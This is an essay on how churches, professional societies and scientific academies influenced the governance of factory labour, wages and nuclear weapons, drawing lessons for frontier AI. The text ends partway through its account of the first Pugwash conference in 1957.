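# How churches, professional societies and scientific academies have shaped the governance of powerful technologies, and what that suggests for frontier AI

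## Who the moral authorities are and how their influence is judged

A non-state moral authority is a body that people heed because they think it competent or right on moral questions, not because it can compel them by law. Churches, professional societies and scientific academies are the main examples. For about two centuries, they have tried to set limits on powerful technologies, including limits on factory hours, nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and what doctors may do to patients. Some of those limits lasted. These kinds of bodies now want a say over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Most of the evidence on whether they will get one comes from this earlier record.

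Hall and Biersteker, in *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, treat authority as power that the people subject to it accept as legitimate, without coercion. They class the authority of religious movements and campaigning organisations as "moral", separate from that of markets and mafias. They say people may accept authority out of persuasion, trust or apathy, so a lack of objection to a bishop's view does not necessarily mean that people agree with it.

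### What each body can offer or withhold

A weak government will make concessions to get a church's blessing. *Weapons of the Meek* (Grzymala-Busse, 2014), a comparison of Christian churches in modern democracies, describes this bargain in communist Poland, where the Catholic Church calmed the public after the protests of 1956 and again in 1980–81, and got policy concessions and a voice on joint committees in return. A church can also withhold its support. After Italy's unification in the nineteenth century, the Vatican forbade Catholics to take part in the new state's politics, on pain of excommunication. Grzymala-Busse thinks this kind of standing is easily lost, because it depends on the public seeing the church as a defender of the whole nation, and a church that campaigns for one party starts to look like another faction.

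Professional societies mostly influence their own members. They can give members a credential and a good reputation, and can take both away. They also influence members more subtly through training, which teaches people what to value as well as what to do. Academies have the least to withhold. A government that dislikes an academy's report can ignore it, usually with some embarrassment.

Several of these bodies are only loosely "non-state". The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, exchanges ambassadors with most countries, signs treaties and has permanent observer status at the United Nations. Bishops of the Church of England hold 26 seats in the House of Lords. Congress chartered the US National Academy of Sciences in 1863, and federal agencies pay for much of its advice. German physicians must by law belong to a medical chamber that polices their conduct. It makes more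 sense to judge each act than the body behind it. A pope's letter that persuades a Brazilian employer works by moral authority, while a treaty between the Holy See and Brazil is closer to ordinary diplomacy. For academies, the concern is that whoever funds the advice may also choose the question it addresses.

### Four technologies

Powered mills spread through Britain from the late eighteenth century, and Parliament limited children's hours in them in 1833. Pope Leo XIII addressed wages and unions in 1891 in *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical, or formal papal teaching letter to the Catholic Church. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, and scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting at the Pugwash conferences in 1957. Genetic engineering became a public question in 1973, when biologists reported that they could join DNA from different sources and copy it in bacteria. Two years later,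 biologists agreed on safety guidelines at Asilomar in California. In medicine, the modern rules on research with human subjects developed from the Nuremberg judgment of 1947 through the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki of 1964.

These cases differ in who controlled the work, which affected what an outside body could do about it. Factories had thousands of owners, while a few governments control nuclear weapons. Genetic engineering began in university laboratories that depended on public grants, and doctors need a licence to practise medicine.

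### Six ways of exerting influence

- Pronouncement is a public statement of what is right, such as an encyclical, a bishops' pastoral letter or an open letter. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto of 1955 on the danger of nuclear war is one.
- Rule drafting means writing text that a government, funder or court later adopts. John Charles McQuaid, the future Archbishop of Dublin, helped to write the first draft of the article on religion in Ireland's constitution of 1937.
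- Gatekeeping means controlling something people need in order to work: a licence, a grant, publication or a hospital post. From 2020 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, a leading venue for AI research, required authors to submit a statement on the ethics and social consequences of their work.
- Organisation building means creating or running the bodies that carry a norm day to day, such as unions, parties, hospitals and campaigns. The Catholic Church in Ireland controlled nearly all the country's primary schools for much of the twentieth century.
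- A private channel is confidential access to officials, or to experts on the other side of a conflict. A commission that Poland's communist government set up with the Catholic Church was still meeting in 2014, nearly seventy years later.
- Withdrawal means refusing to do the work, alone or through an agreed moratorium. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked other biologists to put off certain DNA experiments until a conference could meet.

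One episode often combines several of these mechanisms. The biologists of 1974, for example, began with withdrawal and ended up drafting rules. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues for this wider view of governance as whatever steers a technology, including training and research culture, rather than regulation alone. Pronouncement is the easiest mechanism to see, but not necessarily the strongest. Grzymala-Busse thinks that churches do better by drafting laws, vetting officials and running schools than by mobilising voters for an allied party.

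### Uncertain governments and their experts

Haas (1992) argued in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, that governments listen to experts when they don't know what their own interests require. He called these experts an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for weighing evidence, and a policy they want adopted.

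The process starts with a shock or a technical problem that ministers don't understand, such as possible damage to the ozone layer. Ministers can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Experts explain the causes and likely consequences, and in doing so they rule out some options and sometimes change what ministers see as the national interest. Some of the experts then move into agencies and international secretariats, and the policy can outlast the crisis that produced it.

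By this definition, a whole profession is not an epistemic community. Economists share methods but not a goal, though Keynesian economists at a given time might share both. Interest groups don't qualify either. Haas claims that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if the facts contradicted their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on. So where his theory applies to an academy or a medical society, it will usually apply to a committed group inside it. Churches fit less well because their claim to be heard rests largely on doctrine. Still, *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), a review of the research, includes a study of religious actors in South Africa and Northern Ireland among the few that extend the idea beyond scientists.

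Cross proposes that the more cohesive a community of experts is, the greater its influence on policy. One of the theory's original cases does not fit this well. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited an American community of arms control experts with a key part in the shared ideas behind nuclear arms control, but described that community as several factions with common ground against their rivals. A common opponent may unite experts enough for them to influence policy.

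Three findings would count against Haas's theory. Countries might adopt the same policy at the same time whether or not they had such experts. Ministers might settle on a policy first and then choose advisers who agreed with it. Or uncertain governments might face a united expert view and regularly ignore it. Haas partly concedes the second point, noting that leaders sometimes call in experts to justify a decision or to spread the blame when it goes wrong. He also reports that earlier studies had found scientists' influence on American policy to be small and short-lived. He does not resolve a further difficulty. If a government ignores its experts, a defender of the theory can always reply that the government wasn't uncertain enough, so the theory can be tested only where somebody has measured the uncertainty beforehand. Other scholars of international relations have complained that the framework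 describes more than it explains, and *Bureaucratic and Market Sources of Epistemic Authority* is one attempt to repair it.

### How a norm spreads

The second theory starts from conviction. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divide its development into emergence, cascade and internalisation.

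Norms emerge because particular people push them. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and pressed for the treaty that protects medics and the wounded. Finnemore and Sikkink call such people norm entrepreneurs, and say they need an organisation to work from. Norm entrepreneurs must first persuade a critical mass of states. Other governments then adopt the norm because their peers have, out of a wish for legitimacy, conformity or esteem, in a stage called the cascade. In the last stage, people no longer argue about the norm, and professions do much to maintain it by teaching it to new members.

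The clearest numbers are for women's suffrage. By 1930, 82 years after the campaign's start in 1848, twenty states had adopted it, about a third of those that existed at the time, and all had done so under strong pressure from campaigners at home. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including states that had no such campaign. The campaign against land mines won the support of roughly the same fraction, 60 states, in May 1997, and that December 124 states joined the treaty to ban them. Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states matter more than others, and that the support of Britain and France, both producers of mines, probably helped.

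A norm's content also seems to affect whether it spreads. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink found that norms spread well when they protect innocent people from bodily harm, especially when the chain from cause to harm is short, or when they concern legal equality. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's votes also campaigned against alcohol, but that norm never reached a tipping point. Richard Price questioned whether content explains a norm's success, pointing out that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet only they attracted such a prohibition.

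The theory would be weaker if late adopters needed domestic campaigns as much as early ones did, or if adoption tracked some other change, such as rising incomes. The threshold is its weak point. Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has explained why norms tip, or how to predict where and when they will. With hindsight, a researcher can find a tipping point in almost any curve that climbs slowly and then fast, and the one-third figure is based on a handful of cases.

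### What counts as a lasting effect

A lasting effect is a change in rules or conduct that is still visible at least ten years later and that probably would not have happened, or would have taken a different form, without the authority. The ten-year threshold is arbitrary, but it is long enough to outlast most governments and most scares. Nothing a church or society has done since late 2016 can meet it yet, including nearly all their work on frontier AI. An authority can also have a lasting effect by shaping a rule that would have come anyway. For example, a government might have regulated DNA research regardless, but scientists might still have decided what the regulations looked like.

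An outcome that falls short of that test can show up at any of four levels. Attention means people notice and discuss the question, and opinion means they change their minds. A formal rule is a law, a funder's condition or a binding professional code. Conduct is what people do in factories, laboratories and hospital wards. Only a change in rules or conduct can count as lasting.

Influence at one level does not guarantee influence at another. Most people in every country Grzymala-Busse examined opposed church influence on politics. About three-quarters did in Ireland and Poland, yet churches in those two countries got laws they wanted. Governments can also acknowledge a norm without adopting it as a rule. The United States refused to sign the land mine treaty but kept explaining why it needed mines in South Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as a sign that American officials recognised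 the norm. They therefore insist on separating evidence that a norm exists from evidence that anyone obeys it.

### The counterfactual, and other traps

The hard part of the test is showing that the change "probably would not have come" otherwise. If a country gave women the vote in 1946 after a long local campaign, the campaigners' claim to credit would be weaker than it would have been in 1906, because by 1946 countries without campaigns were doing the same.

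An authority may also seem to lead public opinion when it is following it, since church leaders and scientists may speak out once a cause is already winning. Influence is similarly hard to judge during political upheaval. Grzymala-Busse finds that churches gain the most access when a regime has collapsed or a new state is forming, but many laws would change at those moments with or without a church.

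Haas recommended that researchers work out who belonged to the group and what they believed, trace what they did and when, and name the credible alternatives that their influence closed off. He also recommended comparing countries where the group was active with countries where it was not, and policy before and after its active period. These recommendations still hold up. The tracing is now called process tracing, which means following documents step by step to see whether a supposed cause led to an outcome. Researchers can also use a natural experiment, a real event that exposed some people and not others, or that happened on a known date, to estimate the event's effect. None of these methods gives certainty about a single case, but a claim that survives two of them deserves more belief than one that rests on a plausible story.

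Researchers pay too much attention to famous successes and too little to failures such as temperance. Cross complains that most research on epistemic communities examines single cases, usually involving scientists, and mentions a study of European acid rain policy whose author admitted to picking an easy test. Famous successes then become more famous as people invoke them. Sundaram notes that people in nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI have all hoped for an "Asilomar moment", though the 1975 meeting left biological warfare and gene therapy off its agenda.

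Much of the history also comes from people who took part or approved. Sundaram's account of why the biologists paused in 1974 draws on Berg's later recollections, which may be accurate but are hardly neutral. Participants can also misjudge why they failed. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, observes that public health professionals tend to blame their own poor communication when governments ignore them, whereas political scientists would look for other causes.

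Influence can also be underestimated. Once people fully internalise a norm, nobody bothers to defend it, so the most complete successes can leave the least evidence. Private conversations with officials work because they are private, so historians who rely on published documents will tend to overrate public pronouncements and miss those conversations until the files open.

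## Archives on industrial labour: factory hours, the living wage and the unions

Of the four technologies, factory work has the longest written record. Parliament printed the evidence given to its committees, the Vatican kept the drafts of its encyclical, and American churchmen collected sworn statements from steelworkers. Historians can use these papers to check who first asked for a limit, who wrote the text that became law, and what else was happening at the time.

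### The British Factory Acts

Lancashire cotton spinners were campaigning for shorter hours in the 1810s, before any famous evangelical took up the cause. Parliament had also passed several weak laws on children's hours by the time one did. By the early 1830s workers in the mill towns had formed Short Time Committees, which raised money, gathered petitions and found witnesses.

The evangelicals brought access to Parliament and language that respectable people already responded to. In 1830 Richard Oastler, a Tory land agent and devout Anglican, wrote to the *Leeds Mercury* comparing child labour in Yorkshire's mills with slavery in the colonies. Michael Sadler, a Tory MP, proposed a ten-hour limit for everyone under 18 and in 1832 chaired a committee that heard from injured mill hands. Physicians and surgeons also testified, and their evidence helped to counter the owners' claim that light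 work did children no harm.

Sadler lost his seat that December. The committees sent a clergyman, George Bull, to London to find a replacement, and he recruited Lord Ashley, later the Earl of Shaftesbury. The campaign was already under way when Ashley joined it, though popular histories often treat him as its author.

Mill owners complained that Sadler had heard only one side, and the Commons agreed, by a single vote, to set up a royal commission. Its leading members, including the civil servant Edwin Chadwick, thought that children needed protection and that adults could bargain for themselves. Moral campaigners had forced Parliament to act, but the Act of 1833 followed the commissioners' advice. In most textile mills it barred children under nine and limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week and those under 18 to 69. The workers' committees were furious. They had wanted a single ten-hour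 limit for everyone under 18, expecting that mills couldn't run without their young workers and that the adults would go home too. Under the new law, owners could work the children in relays and keep the adults at their machines.

Earlier laws had relied for enforcement on local magistrates, some of whom owned mills or socialised with mill owners. The 1833 Act created four salaried inspectors with the power to enter mills. Four men could not watch several thousand mills, and until civil registration of births began in 1837 they had no reliable way to prove a child's age. Surgeons certified that a child looked nine, and both parents and owners had reasons to exaggerate the child's age. The inspectors probably mattered most as a source of information. They reported regularly to the Home Secretary, and Leonard Horner, who served until 1859, documented evasions that reformers then quoted in Parliament.

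The Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. John Fielden, a mill owner, carried it through the Commons while Ashley was out of Parliament. A slump helped, because many mills were already on short time and the warning that ten hours would ruin the industry was less convincing. It also helped that many landowners were angry with the manufacturers over the repeal in 1846 of the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain. Some owners went back to relays, which a court allowed, and in 1850 Parliament settled on ten and a half hours within fixed times of day.

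These limits easily pass the ten-year test, and the inspectorate survives as part of Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The evangelicals can fairly claim to have made the law come sooner, but Britain would probably have had a factory law without them, because the spinners started campaigning so early and many other people wanted one by the 1840s.

### What Leo XIII wrote, and who wrote it

English workers had already won some of what the Pope recommended in his 1891 encyclical, *Rerum Novarum*. The Irish Jesuits' *A retrospective on Rerum Novarum* describes a Catholic reader who at first dismissed the encyclical as platitudes, partly because it did not explain how anyone would get a living wage. He later considered it a masterpiece.

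Leo XIII opened *Rerum Novarum* by describing a spirit of revolutionary change that he thought had spread from politics into economic life. He condemned socialism and defended private property, then discussed wages, the state and workers' associations. The drafts show that these passages were contested. According to *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* (2012), a sceptical history of the text, Leo wrote none of it. A Jesuit, Matteo Liberatore, wrote the first draft, and a Dominican cardinal, Tommaso Zigliara, revised it.

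Liberatore argued that labour was not a commodity and that the market should not set its price. He favoured a wage that would support a family. Zigliara preferred a lower standard, enough for the worker himself, and his version prevailed, with an added remark about earning enough to save. One passage of the final text requires enough for a frugal worker, but a later one imagines him comfortably supporting a wife and children, so readers who wanted a family wage could find support for it there.

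Zigliara wrote a cautious approval of state intervention. Catholics had quarrelled over this for years, with a congress at Liège in favour and another at Angers against. The encyclical left wages to associations in ordinary circumstances and reserved state intervention for extreme cases.

The encyclical's position on associations is its most disputed part. Liberatore wanted bodies that joined employers and workers in each industry, and the encyclical leaned towards this, though it also allowed associations of workers alone. *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* describes what both drafters had in mind as "confraternities of mutual support and religious observance", and argues that the encyclical's reputation as the workers' charter is false. Church Life Journal's *The Accomplishment of Leo XIII* gives more weight to policy, and identifies just wages and the right to form associations as the encyclical's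 immediate purpose. Both readings can be right. The drafters may have wanted religious confraternities, but a Catholic miner who wanted to join a union could now point to a papal text that allowed workers to organise.

Catholic unions spread in Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and France, and some of them still exist. *The Myth of Rerum Novarum* traces them to the church's ban on Catholics joining with non-Catholics rather than to the encyclical. The dates offer some support for this, since cotton workers in Ghent founded an anti-socialist union in 1886, five years before the encyclical. Separate Catholic unions may also have hurt workers by splitting them, since employers could play one federation against the other. Still, the unions were a considerable success as organisations, and they contributed to the Christian democratic parties that later helped build welfare states. The encyclical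 also became the model for later papal letters on social questions, down to Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* of 2026 on AI.

### John A. Ryan and the American minimum wage

Papal teaching influenced American law mainly through the priest John A. Ryan, who published his doctoral thesis as *A Living Wage* in 1906. Its introduction presents the book as a definite theory of wages based on Catholic doctrine, for readers who found preachers vague on the subject. Graban (2017), in *The labor issue in the USA*, credits Ryan with bringing the ideas of *Rerum Novarum* into the United States. Ryan defined a living wage as one "adequate to a decent livelihood", including support for a family. He put it at about $600 a year and thought the state should enforce it.

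Ryan also had secular teachers, including the Wisconsin economist Richard T. Ely, a leader in bringing the Protestant social gospel into economics (Hammond 2010).

Massachusetts passed the first American minimum wage law in 1912. *Monsignor John Ryan on the ethics and economics of minimum wage legislation* (Prasch, 2010) reports that sixteen states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia had such laws by 1923, though not all of them were in operation. Ryan helped to draft Minnesota's. But the legislators' models came from Australia, New Zealand and England, and the National Consumers' League, a largely Protestant and secular body led by Florence Kelley, ran most of the campaign. The laws also covered only women and minors, whereas Ryan's central case was a man with a family to support.

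In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923) the Supreme Court struck down the District of Columbia's minimum-wage law for women as an interference with freedom of contract. It struck down New York's in 1936 but upheld Washington State's the following year, by five votes to four, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*. In 1938 Congress set a federal minimum of 25 cents an hour for men as well as women.

Ryan promoted the idea before and after the Supreme Court's ruling of 1923. He wrote the American bishops' *Program of Social Reconstruction* of 1919, which called for minimum wage laws and social insurance, and later worked with Franklin Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration. Graban finds some of the programme's proposals in New Deal legislation, but by the 1930s trade unionists, settlement workers and economists were making similar proposals, so the overlap is weak evidence of the bishops'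 influence. The Depression and one justice's change of mind better explain why minimum wage laws succeeded when they did. Ryan's best claim to influence is that he made the minimum wage respectable among Catholics, who were a large part of the industrial workforce, at a time when the American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, opposed legal minimum wages for men.

### Did the encyclical shape the Harvester judgment?

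In 1907 H. V. McKay, who made harvesting machines in Victoria, asked an Australian court to exempt him from an excise duty. Parliament had waived the duty for manufacturers who paid "fair and reasonable" wages but had not defined the phrase. In *Ex parte H. V. McKay*, the judge, Henry Bournes Higgins, decided that such wages must meet the normal needs of an average employee "living in a civilized community". He set the minimum for an unskilled man at seven shillings a day, while McKay mostly paid six.

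Catholic writers have long seen Leo XIII's influence in Higgins's judgment. The Catholic Weekly (2016) says the case put the encyclical's philosophy into law, and quotes former prime minister Bob Hawke, who felt on rereading the judgment that it was a reworking of the papal text. Justice Michael Kirby also said that Higgins embraced the Pope's ideas in the 1890s, in a 2004 speech published as the High Court of Australia's *The Centenary Convention*.

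The best evidence that the encyclical influenced Higgins is a similarity in wording. An English version circulating in 1891 refers to supporting a worker in "reasonable and frugal comfort", and Higgins wrote of "a condition of frugal comfort". A later English translation words the passage differently, so a reader comparing modern texts might miss the similarity. Higgins was also on good terms with Melbourne's Catholic archbishop through their shared support for Irish Home Rule.

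Nothing else in the judgment suggests Catholic influence, and Higgins named no pope or encyclical. His figure came from household budgets that nine women gave the court, which averaged £1 12s 5d a week for rent, food and fuel. That left a man on 36 shillings a week with 3s 7d for clothes, boots, lighting, union dues and everything else. Higgins then looked at public employers' wages and found that thirteen of seventeen Victorian councils already paid a minimum of seven shillings a day.

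In a speech published by ACU (2017), the Australian Catholic University, for the judgment's 110th anniversary, a Jesuit examines the case for influence. He accepts that the two men held similar views but wants more evidence that one caused the other's. The speech quotes a good deal of Higgins's own writing. Higgins told the American jurist Felix Frankfurter that his court had found its principles, or invented them, from "the storehouse of justice and humanity", and in his 1922 book he claimed no teacher except experience. The churchman he quoted in support of decent living standards was the Anglican Richard Hooker.

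His silence isn't conclusive. Sectarian feeling was strong enough that an open debt to a pope could have damaged him, and as the son of a Church of Ireland clergyman he had particular reason to keep quiet about one. But a judge in Melbourne could also have learned of the idea without the encyclical. Macarthy (1967) finds that the Australian labour movement as a whole was not demanding a guaranteed living standard before the 1890s, so the idea did gain ground in the encyclical's decade. ATUI's *The Harvester Judgement and the Basic Wage* recounts how union campaigns led liberal reformers in Victoria to pass, in 1896, what the union body calls the world's first compulsory minimum wage.

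The High Court struck down the excise law within a year of the judgment, and McKay never had to pay. Yet the judgment's minimum wage soon applied to most male workers, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Harvester Judgement*. Without a letter, a diary entry or an annotated copy of the encyclical, the pope's influence on the judgment remains a plausible guess.

### The International Labour Organization

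The churches also had a small place in international labour law. Edward Phelan, who helped to establish the International Labour Organization (ILO) in 1919, had read *Rerum Novarum*, and *Irish Social Catholicism and the Development of the Living Wage Doctrine* includes him among the Irish Catholic thinkers who developed the living wage. Only governments, employers and workers vote at the ILO, but churches could still take part through the unions. In 1921 the Dutch government sent a Catholic union leader as its workers' delegate over the protests of the larger socialist federation, and in 1922 the Permanent Court of International Justice upheld the choice. In 1926 the ILO's director, the French socialist Albert Thomas, appointed a Jesuit to his staff to keep in touch with Catholic organisations. This gave the churches a private channel to the ILO but little control over the content of its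 conventions.

The ILO's first convention, in 1919, limited industrial work to eight hours a day. Many American steelworkers were still working twelve hours a day at the time, and the United States did not join the organisation until 1934.

### The twelve-hour day in American steel

Steel is a good case for process tracing because the churches' campaign, the rival causes and the outcome all have dates. If the churches influenced the outcome, their evidence should have reached people with power over the industry, who should then have acted, and the steelmakers should have conceded points the churches had pressed. If cost or the supply of labour decided the outcome, the companies should have conceded when hiring became easier, whatever the clergy did.

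In 1912 a committee headed by Stuyvesant Fish recommended shorter hours, to little effect. On 22 September 1919 steelworkers struck after Elbert Gary, the head of United States Steel, refused to meet union representatives. Early in October the Interchurch World Movement, a fund-raising and missionary venture of some thirty Protestant denominations, called a conference on the strike. The conference declined to condemn Gary's side but voted unanimously for an investigation.

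The Interchurch World Movement's *Report on the Steel Strike of 1919* (1920) drew on about 500 statements from strikers and non-strikers, and on Gary's Senate testimony that 69,000 of the corporation's workers were on the twelve-hour day. A Methodist bishop, Francis McConnell, chaired the commission of inquiry, and professional researchers did much of the fieldwork. Employers and their allies called the investigators Reds, and company spies reported on them as they did on the unions. Between 28 November and 5 December, the commission also privately offered to mediate the strike. The strike leaders accepted its plan, but Gary rejected it. The strike collapsed in January 1920.

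President Wilson's office received the report on 27 July, more than six months too late to help the strikers. It recommended a federal commission to bring workers and employers into "free and open conference", but none followed. Its arithmetic was sometimes loose. The estimate that 350,000 men, women and children were directly affected by the longest hours or the lowest pay seems to come from multiplying some 70,000 workers by a family of five. This assumes that the men with the longest hours were also the lowest paid, and that each had a wife and three children, though many immigrant steelworkers were single. Marshall Olds published a book-length rebuttal in 1923, attacking the report's statistics and its investigators' politics. But the number of men working twelve hours came from Gary, so attacks on the investigators could not discredit it.

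Gary said in 1921 that he expected to abolish the twelve-hour day within about a year, but he did not. In May 1922 President Harding, pressed by his commerce secretary, Herbert Hoover, invited steel executives to dinner at the White House and asked them to end it. The industry appointed a committee. Later that year the Federated American Engineering Societies, a professional body with close ties to Hoover, published a study showing that mills could change to three eight-hour shifts at modest cost.

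In May 1923 the industry's committee refused to end the twelve-hour day, citing a shortage of labour and a likely rise in the price of steel. TIME reported the decision as the latest step in a story that began with the Interchurch report, which suggests that journalists, at least, still connected the two. In early June the Federal Council of Churches, the National Catholic Welfare Council, where Ryan ran the social action work, and a conference of rabbis issued a joint reply. TIME's *How Long?* (1923) put their combined membership at more than 50 million. They accused Gary of breaking his promise of 1921 and argued that economic laws did not have equal standing with the laws of justice. Harding wrote to Gary again later that month, and in early July he announced that the companies had promised to end the twelve-hour day. US Steel began the change in August, moving some men to eight hours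 and others to ten.

The order of events fits the churches' claim fairly well, since the companies refused in May and gave way within about a month of the joint statement. But Harding had made the same request a year earlier without any joint statement, and the American economy had begun to slow by the summer of 1923, which would have eased the labour shortage the steelmakers complained of. American mills would probably have changed within some years anyway, because the steel industries in Britain, Germany and France had already moved to eight-hour shifts around 1919.

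The churches most likely affected when the mills cut hours. After the strike failed, no union there was strong enough to press for shorter hours, but the Interchurch report had documented the grievance, and editors and officials could still cite it after both the union and the Interchurch movement collapsed. Harding and Hoover then applied the pressure that Gary found hard to refuse. Hoover claims much of the credit in his memoirs, but neither they nor the churches' own accounts can settle how much each deserves. Letters showing what the steel executives feared in June 1923 would be better evidence.

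### Did Protestant leaders weaken the unions?

*Janine Giordano Drake on her new book, The Gospel of Church* (Storch, 2023) is an interview with a historian who reads the episode very differently. Drake argues that most white Protestant denominations formed the Federal Council of Churches in 1908 mainly to defeat socialism. Its Social Creed supported higher wages, shorter hours and an end to child labour, but not collective bargaining. The ministers wanted to arbitrate between workers and employers themselves, which left little room for unions with their own authority. During the strike, she says, John D. Rockefeller put an estimated $25 million into the Interchurch campaign, which sent revivalists into steel towns to preach temperance and churchgoing. The famous report came too late to help anyone in the negotiations.

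She is clearly right about the timing, and about most churches. Ernst (1970), in *The Interchurch World Movement and the Great Steel Strike of 1919–1920*, cites research finding that American churches were, on the whole, very hostile to the strikers. The Interchurch movement's leaders also insisted on keeping the inquiry out of the newspapers. Ernst suspects they did not want a controversial report to hurt their fund-raising, but he admits he has no concrete evidence for this, and he finds no sign in their minutes that they tried to suppress the report.

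Her account of the report is harder to accept. Ernst points out that workers' freedom to organise for collective bargaining was one of its primary findings, and the text supports him. It repeatedly calls steel a "no-conference industry" and treats the lack of any means of bargaining as the key to the dispute. The commission also tried to settle the strike. The Federal Council's revised creed of 1912 also endorsed employees' right to organise, though few member churches acted on it.

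The strike would probably have failed even without the revival meetings. US Steel controlled about half the industry, dismissed union men and spied on the rest, while the organisers had to hold together a committee of 24 separate unions during a national panic about Bolshevism. To show that the revivals made a difference, someone would need to compare steel towns that had them with similar towns that did not.

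Drake's argument fits 1923 better than 1919. The historian Donald Meyer complained that the Interchurch report diverted attention from collective bargaining to the scandal of the twelve-hour shift. Ernst shows that this is unfair to the report, but it describes what happened next well. Clergy, newspapers and the President could condemn a twelve-hour day without taking a side on unions, and Gary could abolish it without sharing any control of his mills. US Steel did not recognise a union until 1937, after Congress had given workers a legal right to organise and a new committee had signed up much of its workforce.

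## Archives on nuclear weapons: scientists, physicians and bishops

Harding could press the steelmakers because they answered to public opinion and to Washington. Scientists who wanted limits on nuclear weapons had no one in Harding's position to turn to, because the government that could set the limits was also building the bomb. It also employed many of these scientists and had sworn them to secrecy.

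### The physicists and the state, 1944–1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr first made his case in private. In 1944 he met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt separately and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

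The next attempt came from the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, where seven scientists, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished a report for the Secretary of War on 11 June 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) opposed dropping the bomb on a Japanese city without warning and proposed demonstrating it on uninhabited ground first. The scientists expected that if the United States used the bomb by surprise, it would lose the trust it needed for an agreement on control. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), they also warned that other countries might have bombs within ten years. The Soviet Union took four years and Britain seven.

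The scientists said in the preamble to their report that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy. The government also had other scientific advisers. The Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had already decided on 1 June in favour of using it without warning. J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton made up its scientific panel. The *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), dated 16 June, suggested telling Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand, but found no acceptable alternative to using it on a military target. The committee confirmed its decision on 21 June.

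In Haas's theory, governments turn to experts when they are uncertain. Truman's advisers were certain of their main goal, ending the war, and the experts they consulted disagreed with those in Chicago. Secrecy also kept the dissenters from appealing to anyone else. A united scientific panel might have secured a delay or a warning, but the papers give little reason to think it would have stopped the bombing.

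Scientists had more influence once the bomb was public. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. Oppenheimer and other senior scientists supported it, but most of the younger ones did not. About thirty of the younger scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby, give interviews and speak on the radio. They backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 and put a commission of five civilians in charge.

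Civilian control has lasted, and the Department of Energy, a civilian agency, still runs the American weapons laboratories. The scientists could lobby an open legislature and support a rival bill, and they weren't asking anybody to give up a weapon. Their victory did not limit the arsenal, which on Zaidi and Dafoe's figures grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The act also kept a strict system of secrecy that many of them had opposed. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, thinks that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into civilian control than into examining plans for international control.

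### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal endorsed a plan for international control that Oppenheimer had largely drafted, even though it was radical. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium mines, run every dangerous plant, and spread those plants among countries so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed. States could still run power reactors, because the drafters thought that adding another isotope would make reactor fuel useless for bombs. Other scientists soon pointed out, correctly, that this method was unreliable.

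Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan at the UN, and let him change it. Baruch removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, added "swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and gave mining back to private companies. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as the first step. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its atomic progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the Americans gave up anything.

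The Soviet Union countered with a plan for the United States to destroy its bombs first. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe think better drafting would not have changed the outcome. Stalin had committed himself after August 1945 to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors, while many American officials wanted to keep the monopoly as long as they could. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

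Oppenheimer's influence depended on officials who could give his plan to someone else. In 1949 he and other government advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered work on it anyway. His career as an adviser ended in 1954, when the government took away his security clearance (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

### How Pugwash worked

An American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 gave scientists a new audience. The bomb exploded with far more force than its designers expected, and fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew. In 1955 the Russell-Einstein manifesto urged scientists to confer. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton.

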